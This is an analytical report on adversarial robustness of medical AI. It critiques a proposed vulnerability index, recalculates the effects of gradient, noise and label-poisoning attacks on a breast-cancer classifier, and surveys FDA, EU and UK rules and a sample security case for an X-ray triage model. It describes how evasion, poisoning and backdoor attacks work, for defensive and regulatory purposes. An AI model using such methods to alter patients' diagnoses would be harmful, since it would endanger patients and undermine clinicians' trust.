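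The larger size of the noise could be part of the answer. Its variance of 0.05 is a standard deviation of 0.22, more than twice the gradient attack's limit of 0.1. But in a linear model with 14 equal weights, the gradient attack would shift the total by 1.4 times one weight, always in the harmful direction. The noise would typically shift it by about 0.84 times one weight, and half the time the shift would help the model.

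The direction of the errors is harder to explain. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a score should cause both kinds of mistake. In a linear model, it can't be expected to overturn a correct answer more than half the time, however large it is. Here it overturned at least 41 of the 70 correct benign readings (59%) and none of the 41 correct cancer readings. A highly nonlinear network could behave this way, but only if the nonlinearity shifted scores almost entirely toward cancer.

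The same problem is more obvious in the gradient test. FGSM uses the true label to push each case away from its correct answer, so it should make cancers look more benign to the network. But it did not make the network miss any of the 42 cancers. Under attack, the network also detected the cancer it had previously missed, which FGSM should have made look even more benign.

The stated scaling method may offer a clue. Brohi and Mastoi write that they used StandardScaler, a standard software tool, to bring every measurement into the range 0 to 1. But StandardScaler subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so values fall on both sides of zero and aren't confined to that range. In the Wisconsin data, the mean nuclear radius averages 14.13 with a standard deviation of 3.52, so a radius of 17.65 becomes +1 and a radius of 10.61 becomes −1.

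Attack programs written for images commonly clip altered values to between 0 and 1, the valid range for scaled pixel values. If the code for HAVA did the same, on the assumption that the measurements already lay in that range, every below-average measurement would become 0, which is the average. A benign biopsy, whose mostly small and regular nuclei give below-average measurements, would then look like a borderline case, and any remaining noise could only push it towards cancer. A malignant biopsy, with mostly above-average values, would stay above average. The model would therefore raise many false alarms, miss no cancers and have nearly the same accuracy whatever the perturbation.

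This matches the two matrices closely, but it is a conjecture. The formulas in the paper include no such cut, and the article's data statement mentions the dataset but not code. A wrong label in the gradient calculation could explain the result of the first test, but not that of the noise test. Running the test cases through the attack code with ε and the noise both set to zero would largely settle the matter. If accuracy still dropped to around 62%, neither attack would have caused the drop.

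The scaling also determines how big the attack was. If StandardScaler worked normally, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.35 units of radius. If the measurements really ran from 0 to 1, it is a tenth of the distance between the smallest and largest values. For a measurement that spans six standard deviations, the attack would be six times as large under the second scaling as under the first.

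HAVA also has smaller weaknesses. It scales the whole dataset before splitting it, so the test cases slightly influence the training data, despite the assurance that no information leaked. FGSM changes each measurement separately, so it may raise a nucleus's radius while lowering its perimeter. That is geometrically implausible, and a simple consistency check might catch it.

The poisoning test is easier to interpret. According to the label-flipping formula, randomly flipping 10% of the labels shouldn't change any decisions, so the network probably lost the nine answers because it memorised wrong labels.

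### The companion study

Brohi and Mastoi published a second paper on the same dataset a few weeks later, *From Accuracy to Vulnerability* (2025). It describes an FGSM attack with ε = 0.01 that cut a similar network's accuracy from 98% to 53%. The paper reports this as a drop of approximately 45.92%, which is 45 divided by 98. This calculation applies the PAVI formula correctly, although the paper doesn't mention PAVI.

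In the companion study, the same researchers used the same attack on the same data with a tenth of HAVA's perturbation budget, but it did more damage, with a PAVI of 45.9% compared with 36.9%. The networks were not identical, and the companion paper states only that the measurements were scaled to between 0 and 1. Scaling alone is unlikely to explain the higher PAVI. If the scaled range spans six standard deviations, a budget of 0.01 is 0.06 standard deviations, still less than HAVA's 0.1, so the attack appears to have been weaker. A PAVI value describes one network under one set of conditions, so values from different papers would be hard to compare.

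The companion study reports that repeated attacks gave consistent results. But FGSM involves no randomness, so repeating it on the same trained network always gives the same result. Retraining the network before each attack would have tested consistency, but the paper doesn't say whether the repeats included retraining.

Before the attack, *From Accuracy to Vulnerability* reports accuracy and also compares about 120 network designs by sensitivity, specificity, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and a "cost index". After the attack, the text gives only accuracy and a general statement that errors rose, with the confusion matrix in a figure. The text therefore omits the measures that would distinguish missed cancers from false alarms, although they matter more after the attack than before it.

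The paper's sensitivity and specificity also appear to be swapped. The best network's sensitivity of 98.53% is 67 out of 68, and its specificity of 97.83% is 45 out of 46. Benign cases are the larger group in this dataset, so the 68 were probably benign, whereas sensitivity should be measured on malignant cases. The paper describes a stratified test set, which would have 72 benign and 42 malignant cases rather than 68 and 46. Other rows imply a test set of 60 and 54, so the search compared some designs on different patients.

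### What the index offers

PAVI is easy to calculate and explain, and it measures attacks on training data and on inputs on the same scale. Under HAVA, developers run several attacks, fix the worst problem and test again, which is better than testing once. Most of the criticisms above are possible only because the paper includes its matrices in full, and many papers on medical attacks don't.

Brohi and Mastoi concede that PAVI does not predict a weakness before an attack. They recommend that future work add precision, recall (also called sensitivity) and F1, vary ε and the amount of noise, and try the procedure on medical images. They leave users to decide which PAVI values count as low, medium or high for a given model.

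Of the proposed additional measures, recall would have revealed the missed cancers. F1 would still have made poisoning look mildest, because it gives equal weight to precision and recall. It is 0.96 before the attacks, 0.66 under the gradient attack and noise, and 0.87 after poisoning.

Varying the attack settings could change the ranking. *Adversarial robustness enhancement in deep learning based breast …*, another breast-cancer study, reports the opposite order, with 66% accuracy after poisoning and 92% after a gradient attack. Its figures call for caution, because it reports lower accuracy with a defence against the gradient attack (79%) than under the attack itself. Even so, there is no common scale for comparing the strength of flipping 10% of labels with that of shifting measurements by 0.1, so the ranking depends largely on the settings chosen.

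Non-exhaustive searches of the web, preprints and PubMed Central found no published reply to PAVI and no use of it by other researchers.

### Measures that weigh the errors

The simplest improvement is to report the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately, with confidence intervals. This needs no new index and no judgement about how heavily to weigh a missed cancer. It would also expose a program that calls every case benign, because its sensitivity would be zero.

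A hospital that needs one number can calculate a cost from the same counts, w × missed cancers + false alarms. The choice of w should be public, because it determines the outcome:

| Value of w | No attack | Gradient | Poisoning | Noise | Every case called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 44 | 12 | 43 | 42 |
| 3 | 5 | 44 | 18 | 43 | 126 |
| 12 | 14 | 44 | 45 | 43 | 504 |
| 24 | 26 | 44 | 81 | 43 | 1,008 |

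Published weights show how hard it is to choose w. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice from AI models, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. If a missed cancer counts as severe and an unnecessary biopsy as mild, w is 24 and poisoning is the worst attack. If the biopsy counts as moderate, w is 3 and the gradient attack is the worst. The researchers chose these weights to keep the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't measure how much patients suffer.

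Weighting missed cancers more heavily than false alarms can also mislead when the weight, w, is very large. Once w exceeds 42, the network under the gradient attack scores better than the unattacked one, because the one additional cancer it catches outweighs its 42 extra false alarms. A clinic would soon stop using software that flagged 61% of healthy patients, but a simple weighted sum doesn't account for that.

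The break-even point of 11.7 also applies only to this mixture of patients, 37% of whom had cancer. With π for the share of patients who have cancer and the error rates from the two tests, poisoning becomes worse than the gradient attack when

w > 6.8 × (1 − π) / π

If 10% of patients had cancer, the break-even point would be about 61. Cancer is much rarer among people being screened, so a screening service would have more reason to worry about the false alarms. Each hospital would have to redo the calculation for its own patients.

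For models that answer in text, researchers have built severity into the measure, as Lee and colleagues did with the clinical harm event rate in *MPIB*. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded 259 planted treatment suggestions on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death, and the researchers excluded the 13 graded harmless. Clinician grading takes more work than counting errors, but it distinguishes suggestions that could kill a patient from less harmful ones.

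Adding up grades can hide the same information. In *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) score medical image-text models from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability and add the scores, for a total between 0 and 32. A model with the worst score for misinformation and zeros elsewhere would total 4, which they class as low risk. The printed risk levels also overlap. "High" runs from 11 to 25 and "critical" starts at 21, so a score of 23 falls in both.

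An index meant for setting priorities should also include how likely each attack is. PAVI treats an attacker who can rewrite training labels and one who can alter biopsy measurements as equally probable. *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) assesses likelihood and harm separately. Four senior healthcare security experts estimated the likelihood of general types of attack, and a panel of medical experts rated several weighted aspects of the harm. Such estimates are subjective, particularly for attacks with no confirmed cases, but readers can at least see and dispute them.

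Any of these totals can still hide an attack on one group of patients. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 cancers and clears 810 of 900 healthy patients. Ten of the cancers are in a minority group, and the model detects nine of them. If an attack makes it miss all ten, correct answers fall from 900 to 891, for a PAVI of 1%, while sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to zero. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a pneumonia scenario of this kind. Finding such an attack requires separate results for each group and enough diseased patients in each to measure them. The Wisconsin dataset can't supply either, because its records contain only an identifier, the diagnosis and measurements of cell nuclei.

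## What regulators and standards require, and what a security case needs

A manufacturer that has measured how its model behaves under attack must still persuade a regulator, and later a hospital, that the product is secure enough to use. In late 2026, the rules in force covered updates, software components and network security extensively, but none of the main American or European rules explicitly required tests with poisoned data or adversarial examples.

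### American law and FDA guidance

The main binding rule in the United States is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It has applied since 29 March 2023 to manufacturers that ask FDA for permission to sell a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a USB port as an ability to connect, so an X-ray model on a hospital network clearly qualifies. The manufacturer must provide:

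- a plan to find, disclose and fix vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale
- processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, including regular updates and urgent fixes for critical flaws
- a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

The section doesn't name poisoning or adversarial examples, and it sets no numerical threshold. It also doesn't apply to products that FDA authorised earlier, unless the manufacturer changes them enough to need a new submission.

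FDA issued the current version of its premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. Most of it consists of recommendations, and manufacturers may choose another way to meet the law. FDA recommends vulnerability testing, which includes feeding the software malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It also recommends that manufacturers report who did the penetration testing, how independent the testers were, how long they spent and what they found. Neither the main text nor the appendix on security controls mentions poisoning, adversarial examples or a pass mark.

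Recommendations still matter because FDA decides whether the product may be sold. Most manufacturers seek clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The agency could ask for more test data and would probably refuse clearance if the data were inadequate. A reviewer could ask similar questions about an X-ray model that fails under a one-grey-level attack, but is not required to.

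The premarket guidance also leaves out most of the privacy risk. FDA generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on safety or effectiveness, and refers manufacturers to privacy laws such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A product could therefore satisfy the guidance even if a membership attack works on some of its patients.

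FDA does name attacks on models in its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers data poisoning, backdoors, data leakage and "model evasion", FDA's term for attacks with adversarial examples. FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026, and a search of news from September onwards found no final version. Even a final version would be non-binding.

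Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how their testing addresses the risks to the model, and should run at least penetration testing and fuzz testing, which sends large numbers of malformed inputs to software to see whether it crashes. A manufacturer could run both properly without learning how its model behaves under projected gradient descent (PGD), because neither test necessarily includes adversarial examples. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file, so fuzz testing's malformed inputs don't cover it, and random changes almost never reproduce the pattern that a gradient attack finds.

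FDA's draft sensibly suggests adversarial training against evasion and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle the loss of accuracy. It also lists adversarial training as a defence against poisoning, but the usual form of the method would not correct a false label.

The draft is much stricter about ordinary validation, for which FDA asks for success criteria fixed in advance, a justified sample size and results for relevant subgroups. If the agency asked for the same in attack tests, manufacturers would find it harder to choose a weak attack after seeing the results.

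FDA is at an earlier stage with generative models. In August, it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering assessing these products somewhat like clinicians, first by benchmarking their knowledge and safe behaviour, then by collecting evidence under clinical conditions. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not commit the agency to anything.

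### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, places binding but general duties on manufacturers. They must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security, and must verify and validate it. They must also state the minimum security measures that a hospital's network needs. The regulation does not mention poisoning or adversarial examples and sets no threshold for robustness.

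Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires testing before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so manufacturers have to justify their own.

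These duties don't yet apply to medical devices because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation to 8 July 2026, and Cooley, a law firm, says it took effect on 27 July. According to Cobalt, another law firm, systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided.

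The later date therefore applies to an ordinary X-ray model. The Act's list of uses also includes emergency patient triage, so a manufacturer whose product ranks emergency patients should check which date applies to it.

The duties may change again before 2028. An analysis of the provisional deal on Mondaq points out that machinery is exempt from direct application of the AI Act but medical devices aren't, so device manufacturers will probably have to follow both the Act and the device rules. Taylor Wessing notes that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework. If legislators adopt it without carrying over the wording of Article 15, the clearest European duty to deal with adversarial examples could weaken before it applies to any medical device.

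Great Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which mention neither kind of attack. In October 2026, officials from the American FDA and the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

| Text | Binding on device makers in late 2026? | Names poisoning or adversarial examples? | Testing | Numerical threshold |
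|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | No | Not specified | None |
| FDA premarket guidance | No | No | Recommends vulnerability and penetration tests | None |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Both | Recommends at least fuzz and penetration tests | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | Requires verification and validation | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | From 2 August 2028 | Both | Requires testing | Left to the manufacturer |

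### Is adversarial testing "rarely mandated"?

Abtahi and colleagues claim in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that regulators and clinical validation procedures rarely require tests of adversarial robustness. They give no citation for that sentence, although they examined FDA guidance and the main American and European privacy laws.

None of the five texts in the table currently requires a manufacturer to test its model by attacking it with crafted inputs or training it on poisoned data. Local rules or a hospital's contract could require more.

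American manufacturers already have a binding duty to provide reasonable assurance of security, and European ones must manage information-security risks according to the state of the art. As attacks on medical models become better known, a manufacturer will find it harder to argue that a competent risk analysis can omit them. But there is no agreed test, so two manufacturers could both claim to have met the same duty after doing very different amounts of work.

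### How the standards fit together

Device makers have long used ISO 14971, the international standard for managing safety risks. It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. Analysts often split the probability in two:

P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, given that situation)

Suppose the hazardous situation is that a patient with a collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue because the model didn't flag the X-ray. Clinicians can estimate the second factor, the probability that the delay harms the patient, from how patients fare after such delays. If the cause is a faulty detector, the manufacturer can also estimate the first factor, the probability that the situation occurs. If there were 20 faults in the last 100,000 X-rays, it can expect roughly the same rate next year, provided the equipment and its use stay the same.

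That method fails if somebody causes the situation on purpose. FDA states that historical data or modelling can't quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident. Suppose that, in ordinary use, the model misreads one X-ray in 10,000 because of a rare pattern in the image. An attacker who discovers the pattern can add it to every X-ray they handle, which may raise the error rate on those images to nearly 100% without any change to the model. FDA likewise notes that a software bug that appears sporadically in normal use may be acceptable until someone learns to trigger it continuously.

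The absence of known attacks offers little reassurance for the same reason. The probability of an attack depends on what attackers know and what they could gain, and both can change in a day if a researcher publishes a working method or an insurer starts paying claims based on the model's output. Defences also change attackers' behaviour, because a hospital that blocks one route makes the others more attractive. FDA's statement is slightly too broad, since years of ransomware attacks do show which kinds of hospital criminals prefer. But there are no confirmed attacks on clinical models from which to estimate a rate.

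Security analysts therefore ask how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. FDA recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety one and refers manufacturers to two American documents. AAMI TIR57 describes the process and how it connects to the safety analysis, while ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets requirements for managing security risk throughout the product's life. The connection between the two analyses matters because a control that reduces one risk can increase the other. For example, a product that rejected every unsigned X-ray might block images from an older scanner, and a patient could lose the faster reading the product is meant to provide.

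The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that lists ways to attack a model. ISO 14971 and general security processes don't include such a list. For models that predict or classify, the taxonomy divides attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and sorts them further by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For generative models, it adds attacks such as prompt injection. Manufacturers can use it as a checklist, but it doesn't rate how serious an attack would be for a particular patient.

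For individual flaws in software, many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. Suppose that any user with an ordinary login can alter X-rays in an image archive over the network. In version 3.1 of the system, the calculation is

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The 0.56 stands for a serious loss of integrity. The last four factors in the second line stand for network access, low complexity, low privileges and no action by anyone else. The sum is 6.43, which the system rounds up to 6.5, a medium score.

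The score would be the same for any AI product connected to that archive, whether the alterations reduced the model's sensitivity from 85% to 80% or to 17%, and whether or not the manufacturer had used adversarial training. Version 3.1 has no field for the perturbation budget, the share of X-rays on which an attack works, the chance that an attack built on another model transfers, or whether a radiologist will see the original image. Version 4.0 lets a hospital record a danger to human safety, but it doesn't measure these things either.

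CVSS also suits flaws that a programmer can fix, but nearly every undefended image model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and no update removes the weakness completely. FDA's recommended performance measures have the same limitation. FDA suggests that manufacturers record the percentage of known vulnerabilities they have patched and how long each patch took, but neither figure would show that a model resists attack at one grey level and fails at two.

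The documents can be used in sequence to assess a single attack. In NIST's taxonomy, an altered X-ray is an evasion attack. The security process covers who could alter it and how, with CVSS scores for any software flaws involved. Tests on the model then measure how often the alteration hides a collapsed lung. The safety analysis under ISO 14971 starts from the delayed diagnosis, and clinicians judge its severity. CVSS scores can't replace the tests on the model and should not be used as probabilities in the safety analysis.

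### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a tester attacks 300 X-rays and the model withstands every attempt. Let p be the true share of such X-rays on which this attack would work. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 0.0099, or about 1%

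If the attack worked on more than 1% of X-rays, at least one failure would have shown up in 95% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 X-rays came from only 30 patients, and an attack tended to succeed or fail on all ten of a patient's images together, the tester would effectively have little more than 30 trials. With 30 trials, the bound would be 9.5%. Repeating FGSM on the same X-ray 300 times would count as one trial.

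The bound applies only to the attack the tester used, with the same settings, on X-rays like those in the test. A model that passes a test against a one-step attack could still fail almost completely under PGD with the same perturbation budget. Repeating the one-step attack on more X-rays wouldn't reveal that weakness. A tester with limited time would usually learn more from a second, adaptive attack than from doubling the sample.

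The 1% is also an average over patients, but an attacker with a copy of the product can test his changes in advance and submit only the X-rays on which they work. His success rate is then 100%, and the 1% limits only how many patients he can choose from.

### A security case for an X-ray triage model

A security case connects a claim about a product to the evidence for it, so that someone else can check each step. FDA doesn't require a document with that name, but it recommends a risk management report that links the threat model, the risk assessment, the SBOM and the tests. FDA also cites IEC TR 80001-2-9, an international technical report on security assurance cases for medical devices on hospital networks.

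The following case is for an invented product that moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the queue. A radiologist later reads every X-ray. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | What the manufacturer states | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker controls the hospital network, knows the model's weights and wants a chosen collapsed lung to stay unflagged | An attacker who alters the image inside the scanner, before it is signed |
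| Claim | If no pixel changes by more than two grey levels out of 255, sensitivity stays at 80% or more | A larger change that still escapes notice |
| Test evidence | An independent team attacked X-rays from 300 patients and counted each as missed if any attack hid the disease | A better attack, or patients unlike those in the test |
| Data provenance | Records show who supplied, labelled and changed each training image, and where the starting network came from | A trusted contributor who supplied poisoned images |
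| Access controls | Scanners sign X-rays, the product checks signatures, and each account has only the access it needs | A stolen signing key |
| Monitoring | Staff review daily flag rates, failed signature checks and unusual logins | An attack on a single patient |
| Retesting | The manufacturer repeats the attacks on every new version of the model before release | An update that reaches hospitals by another route |

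The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay data. The security case needs to cover each of these actions. If the attacker alters an X-ray, the signature check should detect it. If the attacker drops one, it never reaches the model, so the product must leave the X-ray at its normal priority and alert staff that it received no image. If the attacker replays a healthy X-ray from last year, only a signature that covers the patient's identity and the date will reveal it.

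FDA also asks how one attack could harm many patients at once. For this product, the answer would include a backdoor that ships to every hospital and a universal perturbation that works on most X-rays. The manufacturer could reasonably exclude a patch taped to the X-ray detector, but it should state this exclusion so that hospitals can decide who may be alone with the equipment.

All 300 patients in the test had a collapsed lung. The model flagged 276 of them (92%) without an attack and 255 (85%) under the most damaging attack found for each X-ray. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the 85% is about 81%, which supports a claim that the model flags at least 80% of such patients under the attacks tested. With 100 patients and the same 85% result, the lower bound would have been about 78%, too low to support that claim.

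A model that flagged every X-ray would meet a claim about sensitivity alone, so the security case also needs a minimum specificity on unaltered X-rays. It needs a second test in which the attacker tries to cause false alarms, because flagging every X-ray would disable the queue as effectively as flagging none.

Many real models would not meet this claim. The accuracy of Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray model fell to zero at half this budget, and adversarial training might reduce sensitivity more than the hospital would accept. The manufacturer could then make a narrower claim, that altered X-rays can't reach the model undetected, and admit that the model itself has little resistance to them. This security case would be honest, but it would depend entirely on the signatures, so it would not suit a hospital that accepts unsigned images from outside clinics.

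The signature check would also need different evidence. A few dozen varied attempts, with missing signatures, expired keys, swapped patient names and compressed images, would be more informative than 300 X-rays altered in the same way, which would mostly test the same piece of code 300 times. FDA warns against using cyclic redundancy checks to detect tampering. These short codes detect accidental transmission errors, but an attacker can recalculate them after changing the image.

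**Provenance.** Section 524B requires a software bill of materials (SBOM), but nothing in it extends that list to training images or model weights. For a security case, the manufacturer should also name the pre-trained network it started from, so that hospitals can tell which products are affected if someone finds a backdoor in that network. Publishing the name would help an attacker choose a stand-in model with the same pre-training, so giving it to regulators and customers in confidence would be a reasonable compromise.

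**Monitoring.** Suppose the product reads 500 X-rays a day and normally flags 5% of them, or 25. The daily count typically varies by about five in either direction by chance. An attack that suppressed half of all flags would reduce it to 12 or 13, and a few days at that level would be hard to explain by chance. An attack that suppressed one patient's flag would not be noticeable in the count. The radiologist's later reading is a better safeguard for that patient, and the software can help by listing every collapsed lung that the radiologist found and the model missed.

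FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after release but generally doesn't require a plan for devices cleared as equivalent to existing ones, unless the rules for that type of device do. Abtahi and colleagues see privacy law as another obstacle, because HIPAA and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation may restrict the comparison of records across patients and institutions that could reveal poisoning. That concern is fair for a network of hospitals, but daily counts of flags contain no names, and HIPAA's security rule requires organisations to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information.

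**Retesting.** The part of FDA's premarket guidance least suited to AI is its treatment of updates. Manufacturers may submit less documentation for changes that are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. Retraining a model on new X-rays could fit that description, yet it can introduce poisoned images, and it changes every gradient that an attacker would use. FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but manufacturers should not treat retraining as a minor change.

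The team has to build new attacks for each version, because many adversarial examples made for the old weights may fail on the new model even if it is just as vulnerable. Some of the 300 patients should also be new, because developers who see the same test repeatedly begin to tune the model to it. The product should block reinstallation of old versions without special authorisation, as the FDA recommends for software in general, or an intruder could bring back a weaker model.

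Manufacturers can agree on certain future changes with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on such plans for AI devices. If the plan included the attack tests and their pass marks, the manufacturer would have to check whether each update made the approved model less robust.

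### Should robustness testing be compulsory?

Abtahi and colleagues want stronger governance and adversarial testing. The best argument for legally requiring manufacturers to test their models is that they have the weights and the staff to run a white-box attack, while a hospital usually has neither. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing than adversarial training. Without a legal requirement, a manufacturer that tests and publishes poor results looks worse than a competitor that never tested.

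One argument for putting ordinary security first is that attackers of hospitals mostly steal data or lock files. The FDA tells manufacturers to design out any flaw in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, but no comparable list could yet exist for clinical models. Money spent on signatures, encryption and tighter account controls would reduce theft and ransomware as well as image tampering.

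Ordinary security also stops attacks that a robust model can't. A signature check can detect a tumour planted in a scan or a swap of two patients' scans, and access controls can prevent an attacker from overwriting the model's answer.

A strict compulsory pass mark would exclude nearly all the adversarially trained models that Mouton and colleagues tested, while a lenient one would certify models that an attacker could still fool on at least a quarter of patients. Manufacturers would also optimise for the official attack, and Croce and Hein's retests showed that a weak test easily produces a good score.

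These objections apply more to a universal threshold than to a duty to test. A regulator could require manufacturers to attack their models with several strong methods, including an adaptive one, and to give hospitals the results along with the threat model. The acceptable level of robustness could depend on the intended use, as it does under the AI Act. Hospitals would still be responsible for most of their own network security, so model testing and network security would rarely compete for the same budget. They conflict mainly when a manufacturer has to give up accuracy on ordinary patients to improve its model's results under attack, which a duty to test and report wouldn't require.

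The order of priorities also depends on the attacker. An outsider must first get through the hospital's network, so securing it helps against everything he might do next. A dishonest provider who sends altered images to an insurer's model is already an authorised user and may control the scanner that signs them. Network security does little against him, so the model's own resistance to altered images matters much more. If regulators phase in compulsory tests, they could start with products that judge images submitted by someone who profits from the result.
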